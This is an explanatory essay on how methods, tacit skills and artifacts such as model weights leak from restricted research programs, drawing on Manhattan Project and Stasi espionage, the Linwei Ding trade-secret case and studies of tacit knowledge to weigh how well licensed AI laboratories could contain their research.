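# How Know-How and Research Results Spread from Restricted Research Programs

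## What a restricted program tries to keep inside

A restricted program is research that only authorized people may do or see, because it is secret, licensed or both. Governments have run such programs to build nuclear weapons, break codes and study dangerous germs. Some proposals would now ban the development of general AI agents, systems that can pursue goals on their own across most kinds of work, and exempt a few licensed laboratories. These laboratories would continue to study the agents, mainly to learn how to make them safe. But a finding that helps a licensed researcher understand or improve an agent may also help someone outside build one, so the ban depends partly on how well the laboratories keep their results from spreading.

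In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose one heavily guarded international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI, and a moratorium for everyone else. Its researchers would look for designs that people can understand and keep within bounds. One way is to shrink the "black box", the part of a system whose inner workings nobody can follow, while keeping the system's abilities the same. Inside the institution, this technique would serve safety, but outsiders who applied it to the largest existing models might get much more capable ones. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want the institution to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

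A draft treaty that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is stricter. Under its *Article VIII*, an international agency would sort research that improves frontier AI methods or AI chips into "Controlled" work, which is allowed under monitoring, and "Banned" work, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Officials would have to judge a line of research by what an outsider could do with it, which depends on how developers make AI models.

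### Weights, compute, data and algorithms

A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers it multiplies and adds to get from input to output. Current models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. A computer runs the model on a passage, compares the prediction with the text that follows, and works out for each weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. It then shifts each weight a little in that direction and repeats the process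 many times, across much of the public internet.

The think tank CNAS (2026) calls this phase pre-training. In post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by training it on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. The final weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

Three inputs go into this process. Compute is the arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP; the largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Data is the text and other material on which the model trains. Algorithms are the design of the calculation and the procedures for training and running it. To some extent developers can make up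 for less of one input with more of another, which is why researchers speak of effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), gives figures for both factors. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, so it fell by a factor of 2<sup>12/8</sup>, or nearly three, each year. Developers also increased the compute of their largest training runs about fivefold a year, so effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year.

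A ban that capped compute and left research alone would stop only the fivefold part. At a threefold yearly gain, a model that takes 243 units of compute today would take one unit in five years. Scher and colleagues add that progress can come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold by itself, which is roughly two years' progress. The threefold trend comes from years in which thousands of people worked on the problem and mostly published their results, and a ban would surely slow it. Even so, methods are the hardest input for a ban to contain. "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't", as one commenter wrote in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a 2026 list of open questions about one such scheme. Chips are expensive and bulky, and inspectors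 can count them.

### Four things that can escape

Besides its methods, a restricted program can leak feasibility knowledge, which is knowing that something can be done without knowing how. Every government learned from the bombing of Hiroshima that a fission bomb works, but not how to produce the uranium for one. In AI, anyone who tried OpenAI's o-series models from 2024 on could see that a model does better on hard problems if it works through them at length before answering. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count the idea of such "reasoning models" among those that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. A rival who knows that something is feasible no longer has to fear spending years on a dead end. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, observes that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall once somebody has demonstrated it, although cheaper hardware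 accounts for some of the drop.

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so can copy and send without meeting. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) takes this definition from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how weapons designers pass on their craft. Examples include the American bomb blueprints that Soviet spies stole during the Second World War, the source code for a training run, and an internal memo that lists the run's settings.

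Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People gain it by practice or from someone who already has it. Carrigan gives the example of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information, but many of their centrifuges flew apart. Technicians were assembling them with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor that turns 60,000 times a minute or more. AI engineers who have monitored many large training runs have similar tacit knowledge, which lets them tell from early signs that a run is going wrong and which setting to change.

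The glove story also shows a limit of tacit knowledge as a barrier. The rule to wear gloves is easy to state, and it was tacit only because nobody had passed it on. The Iranians found it by trial and error, losing some centrifuges and, in Carrigan's estimate, probably weeks of work. A gap like this delays outsiders, but stopping them would take very many such gaps, or some knowledge that really is hard to put into words.

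Artifacts work whether or not their holder understands them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind thousands of unsecured nuclear weapons and tons of unguarded fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel a bomb. The AI equivalent is the file of model weights. Unlike plutonium, the weights can be stolen by copying them, which leaves the original in place, so nobody finds anything missing.

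### What makes a method hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term algorithmic insight for a new technique or piece of "design know-how" that makes AI systems significantly better in some way developers care about, such as being more capable, cheaper to train and run, or easier to deploy. The term covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes weights, raw data and compute. It also excludes anything already public, unless a company has built a proprietary implementation of the public idea.

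The RAND team sorts insights by the stage at which they apply. Training insights, such as the transformer or a better way to clean data, improve a model before or during its main training. Post-training insights improve an existing model, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Inference insights apply to running a finished model. Some make it cheaper to run, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits, and others improve its answers, for example by prompting it to reason step by step.

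Six properties bear on how well a laboratory can guard an insight and how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Question | What difference it makes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much must a thief copy or remember? | One person can memorize a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines |
| Access | How many people need it for their work? | Each added engineer or contractor is another possible leak |
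| Medium | Is it in code, documents, slides, weights or somebody's head? | A spy may have to break into a computer, or only to befriend an employee |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it from the product? | Users notice a reasoning model; a subtle training trick may leave no trace |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models, chips and tasks? | A widely usable method attracts more thieves |
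| Shelf life | How soon will it go out of date, or someone else find it? | The advantage may last weeks or years |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat size, access, medium and observability as the properties that determine exposure, and transferability and shelf life as the ones that determine value to a thief. Their report sets out five levels of security but does not match particular safeguards to particular kinds of insight, because the same insight usually exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in the code, in a design document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. Somebody can steal the code, photograph the document or get one of those people to reveal the recipe in conversation.

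An insight can take years to find and still be short enough to explain over dinner. A laboratory may run thousands of experiments and come away with one changed step in its method, and a listener who already knows the other steps needs to hear only that one. Chinchilla, one of the most useful training results of 2022, fits in a sentence: for a given amount of compute, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The core idea of the transformer takes only slightly longer to explain. Older designs worked through a passage one word after another, while the transformer relates every word to every other at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel.

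RAND consulted twenty experts for a workshop in May 2025, and participants thought that an idea like the transformer could get out through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Knowing what does not work is also valuable, because it lets the listener skip failed experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The listener needs enough training to use the information, and even then a working implementation can take months. No one knows how long the transformer or the Chinchilla result would have stayed secret, because the researchers published both.

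### Stealing a method and stealing a model

Someone who steals a model's weights can use and adapt the model immediately without doing any research, but newer models will overtake it. A stolen method doesn't provide a working model, but the thief can use it to train better models from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give RLHF as an example. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication could have made all their later language models more usable. Applying a method takes compute, data and engineers, but a thief without them could sell it to a group that has them. Access to a model's weights can also reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

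Weights are easier to contain than know-how because developers can keep them on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves the building. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that called in July 2026 for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). One design in its *AI 2040 transparency plan* caps all outgoing data from a research data center at about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a trillion weights stored at two bytes each would take 23 days to send, even if nothing else used the line, while a two-page description of a training method would take a few thousandths of a second.

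The same plan compares how much would leak under three levels of restriction. If laboratories publish nearly everything except the weights and some data, the AI Futures Project guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders. If they release only redacted reports but researchers can still go home, it guesses 47%, mainly through the researchers. If researchers live on site and cannot communicate with the outside, it guesses 14%. The group calls these numbers very rough and says it has no security expertise, so the ordering deserves more trust than the percentages.

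The group nevertheless recommends publishing. It considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects, and it thinks outsiders can check a laboratory's safety claims only if they can see the research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, supports this from experience. For a report on risks at AI companies, METR had to tie each question to a specific danger in advance, and for months only a few of its staff could see and discuss all the answers. Secrecy at a licensed laboratory would hinder outside checks in the same way. But the AI Futures Project can accept leaks because its plan relies mainly on preventing new algorithmic secrets from arising. A laboratory licensed to study general agents is meant to make discoveries, so it will have such secrets to protect.

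Such secrets get out by four routes: spies steal them, departing staff take them along, outsiders infer them from what they can observe of a program, and other researchers discover them independently. Restricted programs have three main tools to contain them. Compartmentalization gives each person only the information their job requires, classification makes it an offense to disclose certain information to unauthorized people, and publication review lets a censor or an editor delay, cut or block research before release.

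## Espionage: what spies took from the Manhattan Project and how much time it saved

Security officers on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, tapped telephones, read mail and followed scientists. Yet, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015), they caught no spies at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Historians now know of four people there who passed secrets to the Soviet Union. Few thefts from a restricted program are so well documented, and much of what people believe about the value of stolen research comes from this case.

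### What reached Moscow, and when

The Soviets' first big success came from Britain. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee finished a report on whether a uranium bomb was practical, with estimates of its size and cost. John Cairncross, private secretary to the minister who oversaw the work, had been a Soviet agent since the 1930s, and in September he sent Moscow a summary. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the Soviets received the findings at about the same time as American scientists, or slightly before. Britain had sent Washington the full report, but the official in charge of the American program had filed it away without showing it to the physicists.

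The MAUD report contained no working design, and the American plants for the uranium bomb cost more than 40 times what the committee had expected. But Moscow learned from it that competent physicists thought a bomb could be built. By early 1942 several agents had reported that the Americans, the British and the Germans were working on one, and the Soviet government enlarged its own small program that year.

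The most valuable theft came in March 1943. A bomb can use uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is extremely expensive to separate from the common form. The separation took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget. A bomb can also use plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from ordinary uranium and which chemists can extract far more cheaply. Soviet physicists had not thought of using plutonium. They had also calculated that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to make reactors impractical. They learned from the stolen material that the Americans and the British were working on reactors that would run on ordinary uranium and make plutonium for a bomb.

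Once the Soviet physicists knew that their own conclusion was wrong, they found a suitable reactor layout almost immediately, without needing to steal one. The stolen information also led them back to the published research, where they found a 1940 paper by American physicists on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium. They had overlooked it for three years.

Nobody is sure who supplied this material. Ord names Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British program, but adds a question mark. Elsewhere, Ord places the leak in the United States, where Fuchs had not yet arrived. Another candidate is "Perseus", supposedly a physicist who passed on 237 summaries of secret papers that spring. In a reply to a reader, Wellerstein says Perseus might be a real spy, a mistranslation or a hoax.

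The last group of thefts concerned implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb and one of the hardest problems the Americans solved. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, described the work to the Soviets in October 1944. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who made parts for implosion devices, passed on details in September 1945. Fuchs, by then a senior member of the laboratory's theoretical division, provided a very detailed account in October 1945. George Koval, a radiation safety officer at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, reported on one component, probably in 1945.

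In *John Earl Haynes's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian calls Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass a perfect combination from the Soviet point of view. An agency with a single source has to wonder whether that person is exaggerating or lying. Moscow could compare reports on the same device from a senior scientist (Fuchs), a junior scientist (Hall) and a machinist (Greenglass).

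Soviet spies took thousands of pages of documents from the Manhattan Project. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet program, noted in 1944 that the latest batch came to about 3,000 pages, and another Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typewritten pages. Much of this material seems to have come through Arthur Adams, an officer of the GRU (Soviet military intelligence). Klehr and Haynes (2023) report in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* that about 1,000 pages he sent on film reached Moscow in June 1944, and that by August the GRU had passed another 3,869 pages of his material to the bomb program.

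### Why they did it

Money was a minor motive for the spies. Soviet recruiters found that physicists responded better to appeals to the good of the world, and some sources took offers of payment as an insult. Fuchs had been a communist student in Germany while the Nazis were coming to power, and had risked death for communism years before he became a spy. Half a century after his decision to spy, Hall said he had acted out of concern for the balance of power. Wellerstein is a little skeptical and suspects that a teenager's confidence in his own judgment had much to do with it. Greenglass was a communist whose brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, ran a Soviet spy ring. Harry Gold, the courier who collected documents from Fuchs and Greenglass, had no strong politics and seems mainly to have wanted people's approval.

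Koval was the only trained agent of the group. He was born in the United States, moved to the Soviet Union as a young man, studied engineering in Moscow and joined the GRU, which sent him back to the United States as an industrial spy. The U.S. Army then drafted him, noticed his test scores and assigned him to the bomb project without knowing he was a spy. Haynes attributes the assignment to sheer luck.

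It also helped that the Soviet Union was an ally. The United States was openly shipping it weapons, machinery and industrial know-how under the Lend-Lease program. Soviet officers called the stolen papers "Super Lend-Lease" and sent them home through the same airfield as the Lend-Lease goods. Most of the spies could tell themselves that they were helping a friend whom their own government had unfairly shut out. A vetting officer looking for debts and expensive habits would have found little wrong with any of them.

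### Testing the estimate of one to two years

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Historians often estimate that it would have needed another one to two years without its spies, which puts the test between the summers of 1950 and 1951. The Federation of American Scientists likewise mentions about two years "according to some estimates". A biography of Melita Norwood, a British communist who gave Moscow technical information on reactors, credits her with saving five years, according to History News Network's *British spy Melita Norwood helped speed up USSR's atomic bomb programme*. That is hard to believe, both because the biographer was Norwood's friend and because the Soviets would then have needed nine years from Hiroshima with the whole state behind the project.

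Ord takes the argument for the two-year figure from the historian Richard Rhodes. Soviet physicists learned about the plutonium route from stolen papers in March 1943. Without spies, they would have learned about it 29 months later, in August 1945, when the American government published the Smyth Report, its official account of the project. Rhodes estimates that the Soviet bomb came about two years sooner because of this head start.

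This treats a head start in knowledge as nearly equal to a head start in building, but for much of those 29 months the Soviets could do little with what they knew. In 1943 their program had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and only a couple of tons of uranium, while a reactor of the American type needed about 50 tons. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore. Kurchatov estimated that uranium captured in Germany in 1945 brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year, so capturing it may have saved as much time as the low estimate for all the spying.

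Checking the intelligence also used up some of the time it saved, because the Soviets did not fully trust what their agents sent. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can put a number on the time saved, because the Soviets redid all the work themselves. Most of the labor in making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium. Spies sent some information on that too, but the Soviets had to figure out most of it on their own, and they were able to do so. Ord, citing David Holloway's 1994 history of the Soviet program, *Stalin and the Bomb*, notes that Soviet physicists independently solved a basic problem in the theory of the uranium bomb that the American program had missed for two years.

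There are reasons for a higher estimate. Rhodes's argument rests mainly on plutonium, but the spies also told the Soviets about implosion, which the Smyth Report left out. Repeating an experiment that is known to work is much easier than choosing which one to try. The Americans had tried several ways to enrich uranium and make plutonium, some of which failed or were ruinously expensive. Haynes argues that the Soviets learned which of these to skip, and so built their bomb with a fraction of the money and manpower. The saving in money may have mattered as much as the saving in time, because the war had wrecked the Soviet Union.

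It therefore seems fair to guess that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years, though nobody has measured it. Britain provides a rough check, because its scientists, including Fuchs, had worked inside the American project and knew at least as much as the spies reported. Britain still did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. This suggests that knowing how to build the bomb mattered less than deciding to spend whatever it took.

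### How quickly the ideas leaked

Ord concludes from this history that even if a group working on very powerful AI raised its security to the level of Los Alamos, its key ideas would still leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would be close behind, and the group would have almost no time to work on safety once it had a dangerous system. The dates in Ord's account give a wider range of delays.

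| What leaked | When American or British scientists had it | When Moscow had it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MAUD committee's findings | July 1941 | September 1941 | 2 months |
| Plutonium as a bomb material | May 1940 | March 1943 | 34 months |
| Reactors that run on ordinary uranium | July 1939 | March 1943 | 44 months |
| Detailed account of the plutonium bomb | July 1945 (first test) | October 1945 | 3 months |

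The longer lags depend on what counts as the breakthrough. Counting from early 1941, when American physicists isolated plutonium, gives a lag of about two years, which is presumably the source of Ord's upper limit. The lags were shorter for finished products, such as a report or a tested device. By then many people had handled the work, and a spy could recognize what was worth copying. Ideas that a few physicists were still debating took longer to leak.

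The table also leaves out every secret that did not leak. Germany had more reason than anyone to spy on the Manhattan Project, but historians know of no German agent who got inside. German physicists had given up on graphite for reactors because they had wrongly measured how well it would work. The Americans knew it would work, but the Germans never found out. The same secrets that reached Moscow within months or years never reached Berlin, so the lag depends as much on who was spying as on how good the security was.

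Ord admits that the Soviet advantages may have been unusual. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in spy networks before the war and could recruit from communist circles at universities. One former student estimated that about 150 people at Cambridge belonged to communist cells. Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could motivate leaks today, much as communism did then. That seems plausible for AI, because many researchers are used to publishing everything, and some would probably object on principle to a state monopoly on general agents.

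The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that leaked ideas would put rivals just behind. The Soviet Union had a very detailed account of the plutonium bomb by October 1945 but needed another 46 months to test one, because it first had to build an industry. If training a general agent takes a great many chips and inspectors keep track of them, someone who stole ideas from a licensed laboratory would face a similar wait. The wait would be short for a thief who already had the chips.

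### A measured case: East Germany

The atomic spies are a single case, and no one can observe how the 1940s would have gone without them. East Germany's intelligence service, the Stasi, stole technology across the whole economy for two decades, and its index of the stolen material survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used that index to estimate statistically what the theft was worth.

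An earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the data in detail. The index lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, each with a date, a source and keywords such as "microelectronics" or "IBM". The two economists used the 2,000 commonest keywords to match the items to 16 branches of industry. About 100,000 of them concerned computers and electronics. For each branch they also calculated total factor productivity, the output an industry gets from a given amount of labor and capital, in both East and West Germany from 1970 to 1989. They then estimated an equation of this form:

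change in the West–East productivity gap = β × stolen information received earlier + other factors

The other factors include each side's own research, approximated by patent applications, and how far behind the East was at the start. A negative β means that the gap shrank more, or grew less, in industries on which the Stasi had received more information.

This correlation could mislead if the Stasi had aimed its spies at industries that were about to improve anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore reran the analysis using only informants already in place at the start of the period, whom the Stasi could not have chosen in response to later trends. In a separate version, they used the moments when informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both gave somewhat larger effects than the basic estimate. They also found that the stolen information did not predict the gap between West Germany and other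 developed countries, as one would expect if the effect is real.

Their final estimate is that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an industry with 40% of West German productivity would have had just under 35%. This is a respectable gain for an intelligence service, but East German productivity remained far below West Germany's.

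Historians who have studied individual operations are less impressed. Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, concluded that the program ultimately failed because secrecy hindered science and money was spent on stealing technology instead of developing it. In *Out of Sight*, Zatlin follows one of the Stasi's most capable industrial spies and finds that the agency wasted considerable time and resources. The two views can be reconciled, since Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, and an operation can waste most of its effort and still pay for itself through a few good finds.

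The data roughly support this, since the gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality items and were largest in industries already close to the Western level. Page counts are therefore a poor guide to damage. A licensed laboratory would lose most to an outsider that was nearly as advanced and needed only a few of its results. The plutonium reports of 1943 similarly helped physicists who were good enough to use them.

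### Linwei Ding and Google

The best documented theft of AI secrets so far was by Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on making AI chips run more efficiently. The copying began in May 2022, when a young Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). By April 2023 he had copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal cloud account, or about 40 pages a week.

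According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026), the files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other chips, its networking hardware, and the software that ties these together for training large models. Most of this concerns compute, in the terms of the RAND report on algorithmic insights. But it is also practical, explicit knowledge that would help someone who had chips but could not make thousands of them work together.

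Prosecutors said at the trial that Ding had meanwhile founded a company in China and told investors it could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Ding was arrested in March 2024, 22 months after the first theft.

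Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a San Francisco jury took three hours in January 2026 to find Ding guilty on all 14 counts. Seven were for stealing trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires proof that the thief meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of such proof and let the others stand. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as saying the evidence pointed to a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

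Each trade-secret count carries up to ten years in prison. Rosen (2026) reports in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* that Ding was sentenced to 11 months and 29 days. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with a Chinese startup investor, barring Americans from buying significant stakes in them. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

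The thief, inept or not, spent about a year taking documents out of one of the world's most technically able companies, and pitched the results to investors. A professional backed by a foreign intelligence service would presumably have done better and avoided such a pitch.

### Thefts that never reach a court

A case comes to trial only if somebody notices the theft, works out who did it, can prove it with admissible evidence, and wants a trial. Many cases don't meet all four conditions, as the atomic spies show. The FBI identified its first Los Alamos spy, Fuchs, only some years after the war, once American codebreakers had deciphered wartime Soviet cables that pointed to him. Fuchs confessed in 1950, and his description of his courier led investigators to Gold and then to Greenglass. They got to Greenglass only because the Soviets, short of couriers, had broken their own rules by sending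 Gold to both men on one trip.

By the 1950s the FBI had a good idea of what Hall had done. But Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not testify about him, and no prosecutor ever brought charges. The public learned of Hall in the 1990s, after the government released the deciphered cables. Historians did not publicly identify the fourth Los Alamos spy, an engineer named Oscar Seborer, until 2019 (The Moscow Times, *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in US Manhattan Nuclear Project*, 2019). It took historians more than seventy years to identify these four spies, and courts convicted only two of them. There may have been others, because the cables contain cover names that nobody has matched to a person, and Haynes adds that almost nothing is known about the GRU's side of the operation.

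Authorities sometimes identify a spy and choose not to prosecute. In 1944 Army investigators saw Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, meeting Arthur Adams. They had Hiskey called up as a reserve officer and posted to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. On the way there, one of them searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes. Neither Hiskey nor Adams ever stood trial. Klehr and Haynes explain that a trial would have revealed the bomb project and upset relations with an ally, and that much of the evidence came from illegal break-ins. Counterintelligence officers mainly want to stop the leak, and removing a suspect does that faster than prosecuting him.

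An AI company has its own reasons to keep a theft quiet, since a trial exposes its security failures and may require it to explain in court why the stolen material was valuable. A licensed laboratory that worked in secret would be in much the same position as the Army in 1944. The number of convictions is therefore a minimum for the number of thefts, and it doesn't show how much higher the true number is. Convictions are also a biased sample, because careless thieves are easier to catch. And a conviction establishes that someone took the documents, but not whether anyone built something with them.

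## Know-how that travels only with people

The Soviet Union needed almost four years to build an atomic bomb from a detailed description of one. Much of that time went into producing plutonium, but Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, argued in 1995 that the work also took longer because the stolen papers left out skills the Los Alamos staff had never written down. On this view, nuclear weapons depend so much on this tacit knowledge that the world could lose the ability to build them even if every blueprint survived. If AI research is similar, a licensed laboratory should worry more about researchers resigning than about files being stolen.

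### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

The approach comes from Harry Collins, a sociologist who followed British laboratories in the early 1970s as they tried to build a new kind of gas laser. Journals had published the design, but no laboratory got a laser working from papers alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one. Collins (2001) listed laser-building and nuclear weapons among the cases where researchers had shown that tacit knowledge matters.

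MacKenzie and Spinardi give the full argument about weapons in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied is almost impossible to lose. A skill decays if nobody practices it, and once the last people who have it die, others can only recreate it by trial and error, which may be no easier than the first time. So a country copying an existing bomb should find the work nearly as hard as the inventors did, and its copy will probably differ from the original.

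The Manhattan Project provides the first evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some were there because the Army had decided to purify plutonium on site, but most of the unexpected work was engineering that the physicists had taken for granted.

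MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, keeping to unclassified matters. By the 1980s, American designers had the world's fastest computers and simulation programs up to a million lines long. These programs were the most likely means of making the designers' knowledge explicit, but the designers said the programs relied on approximations, and they considered a prediction "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured explosive yield.

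Knowing when to trust the programs took judgment, which newcomers learned by working beside senior designers. They needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up. In the late 1980s the United States had about fifty to seventy fully experienced designers.

These witnesses had an interest in saying so, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case if only people with test experience could vouch for the weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but reply that laboratory staff who favored a ban also believed in tacit knowledge, and that the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not claim the programs were enough on their own.

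The last body of evidence is the history of national programs.

| Country | Development began | First test | Years | Personal contact with an earlier successful team | Began by copying a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

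Every later atomic bomb program took longer than the American one. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they helped write a manual from memory, hoping it would spare Britain most of the original work. In 1944 British planners expected a research establishment of under 400 people. By early 1952 the program employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and it had twice changed the design it meant to copy.

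But the table also counts against the argument, since Britain took longer with its veterans than the Soviet Union did with only papers. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the dates include the time each country spent producing uranium or plutonium, so they don't show how long the design alone would take. They also concede that tacit knowledge seems to matter less for the step from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb. Three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it had.

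Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, opened in 1952 with a supply of fissile material and access to everything Los Alamos had on file, yet its first two tests failed. This is better evidence that files are not enough, though Livermore was deliberately trying something new rather than copying. Iraq is a clearer case. It bought much of its equipment from Western companies, searched the open literature thoroughly and obtained weapons-related software, but after some fifteen years it still had no settled design when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Although an Israeli air raid had set the program back in 1981, its greatest weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

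MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that nuclear weapons could be uninvented only in a limited sense. After perhaps two generations without any design work, a country that wanted a bomb would have to reinvent it with help from the old documents. It would still know that a bomb was possible, and the nuclear power industry and makers of conventional explosives would have kept related skills alive. A crude weapon might also need much less skill than the ones governments have built. In the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, young physicists with no weapons experience produced a design on paper. The need to rebuild tacit knowledge would therefore slow a secret program, perhaps enough for inspectors to notice it. They say in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that lasting disarmament is ultimately a political problem.

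The sociologists Benjamin Sims and Christopher Henke returned to the question in 2012, after American testing had stopped, and described how the weapons laboratories worked to repair the credibility of their knowledge by using simulation and smaller experiments in place of tests. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* also reports that the laboratories trained a new generation of weapons scientists this way, although senior managers still said that the weapons' reliability rested on expert judgment. A test ban alone therefore does not make the skill die out, which would require the laboratories to close or at least stop hiring.

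Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, agrees that the skills matter but denies that lacking them stops a program. A program without them fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer, which gives other governments time to act. Dennis adds that skills do not stay tacit forever. When biologists first used PCR, a method for copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, which laboratories now buy and train people to use.

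### The gas centrifuge

A gas centrifuge separates the two forms of uranium by spinning them at very high speed. The Manhattan Project dropped the method in 1944 because its trial machines kept breaking down. The Austrian physicist Gernot Zippe and other captured scientists solved the problem while working in the Soviet Union. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts that they did so with a few clever engineering changes and needed no new materials or great secret.

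The Soviets knew that such people were a risk. According to the CIA, in the fall of 1952 they took all the Germans at one nuclear institute off classified work, and they sent the first group home only after a "cooling off" period of about two and a half years. The National Security Archive adds that returning scientists spent these years in routine factory jobs. Such a delay only helps if the outside world catches up in the meantime, and it had not when Zippe left in 1956. The Soviets had confiscated his notes, according to Military Wiki's *Gernott Zippe*, but at a conference in Amsterdam the next year he found that the rest of the world was still far behind, and he rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

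Zippe's move shows that a person can carry a technology across a border without any documents. But his knowledge could be written down. His work at Virginia was unclassified, and Carrigan mentions that Iraqi scientists later used one of his reports.

In 1960 the American government tried to restrict the technology again. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes how the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify their centrifuge research. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that classification would work but thought it "worth trying". By late 1966 only 495 Americans had held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons information.

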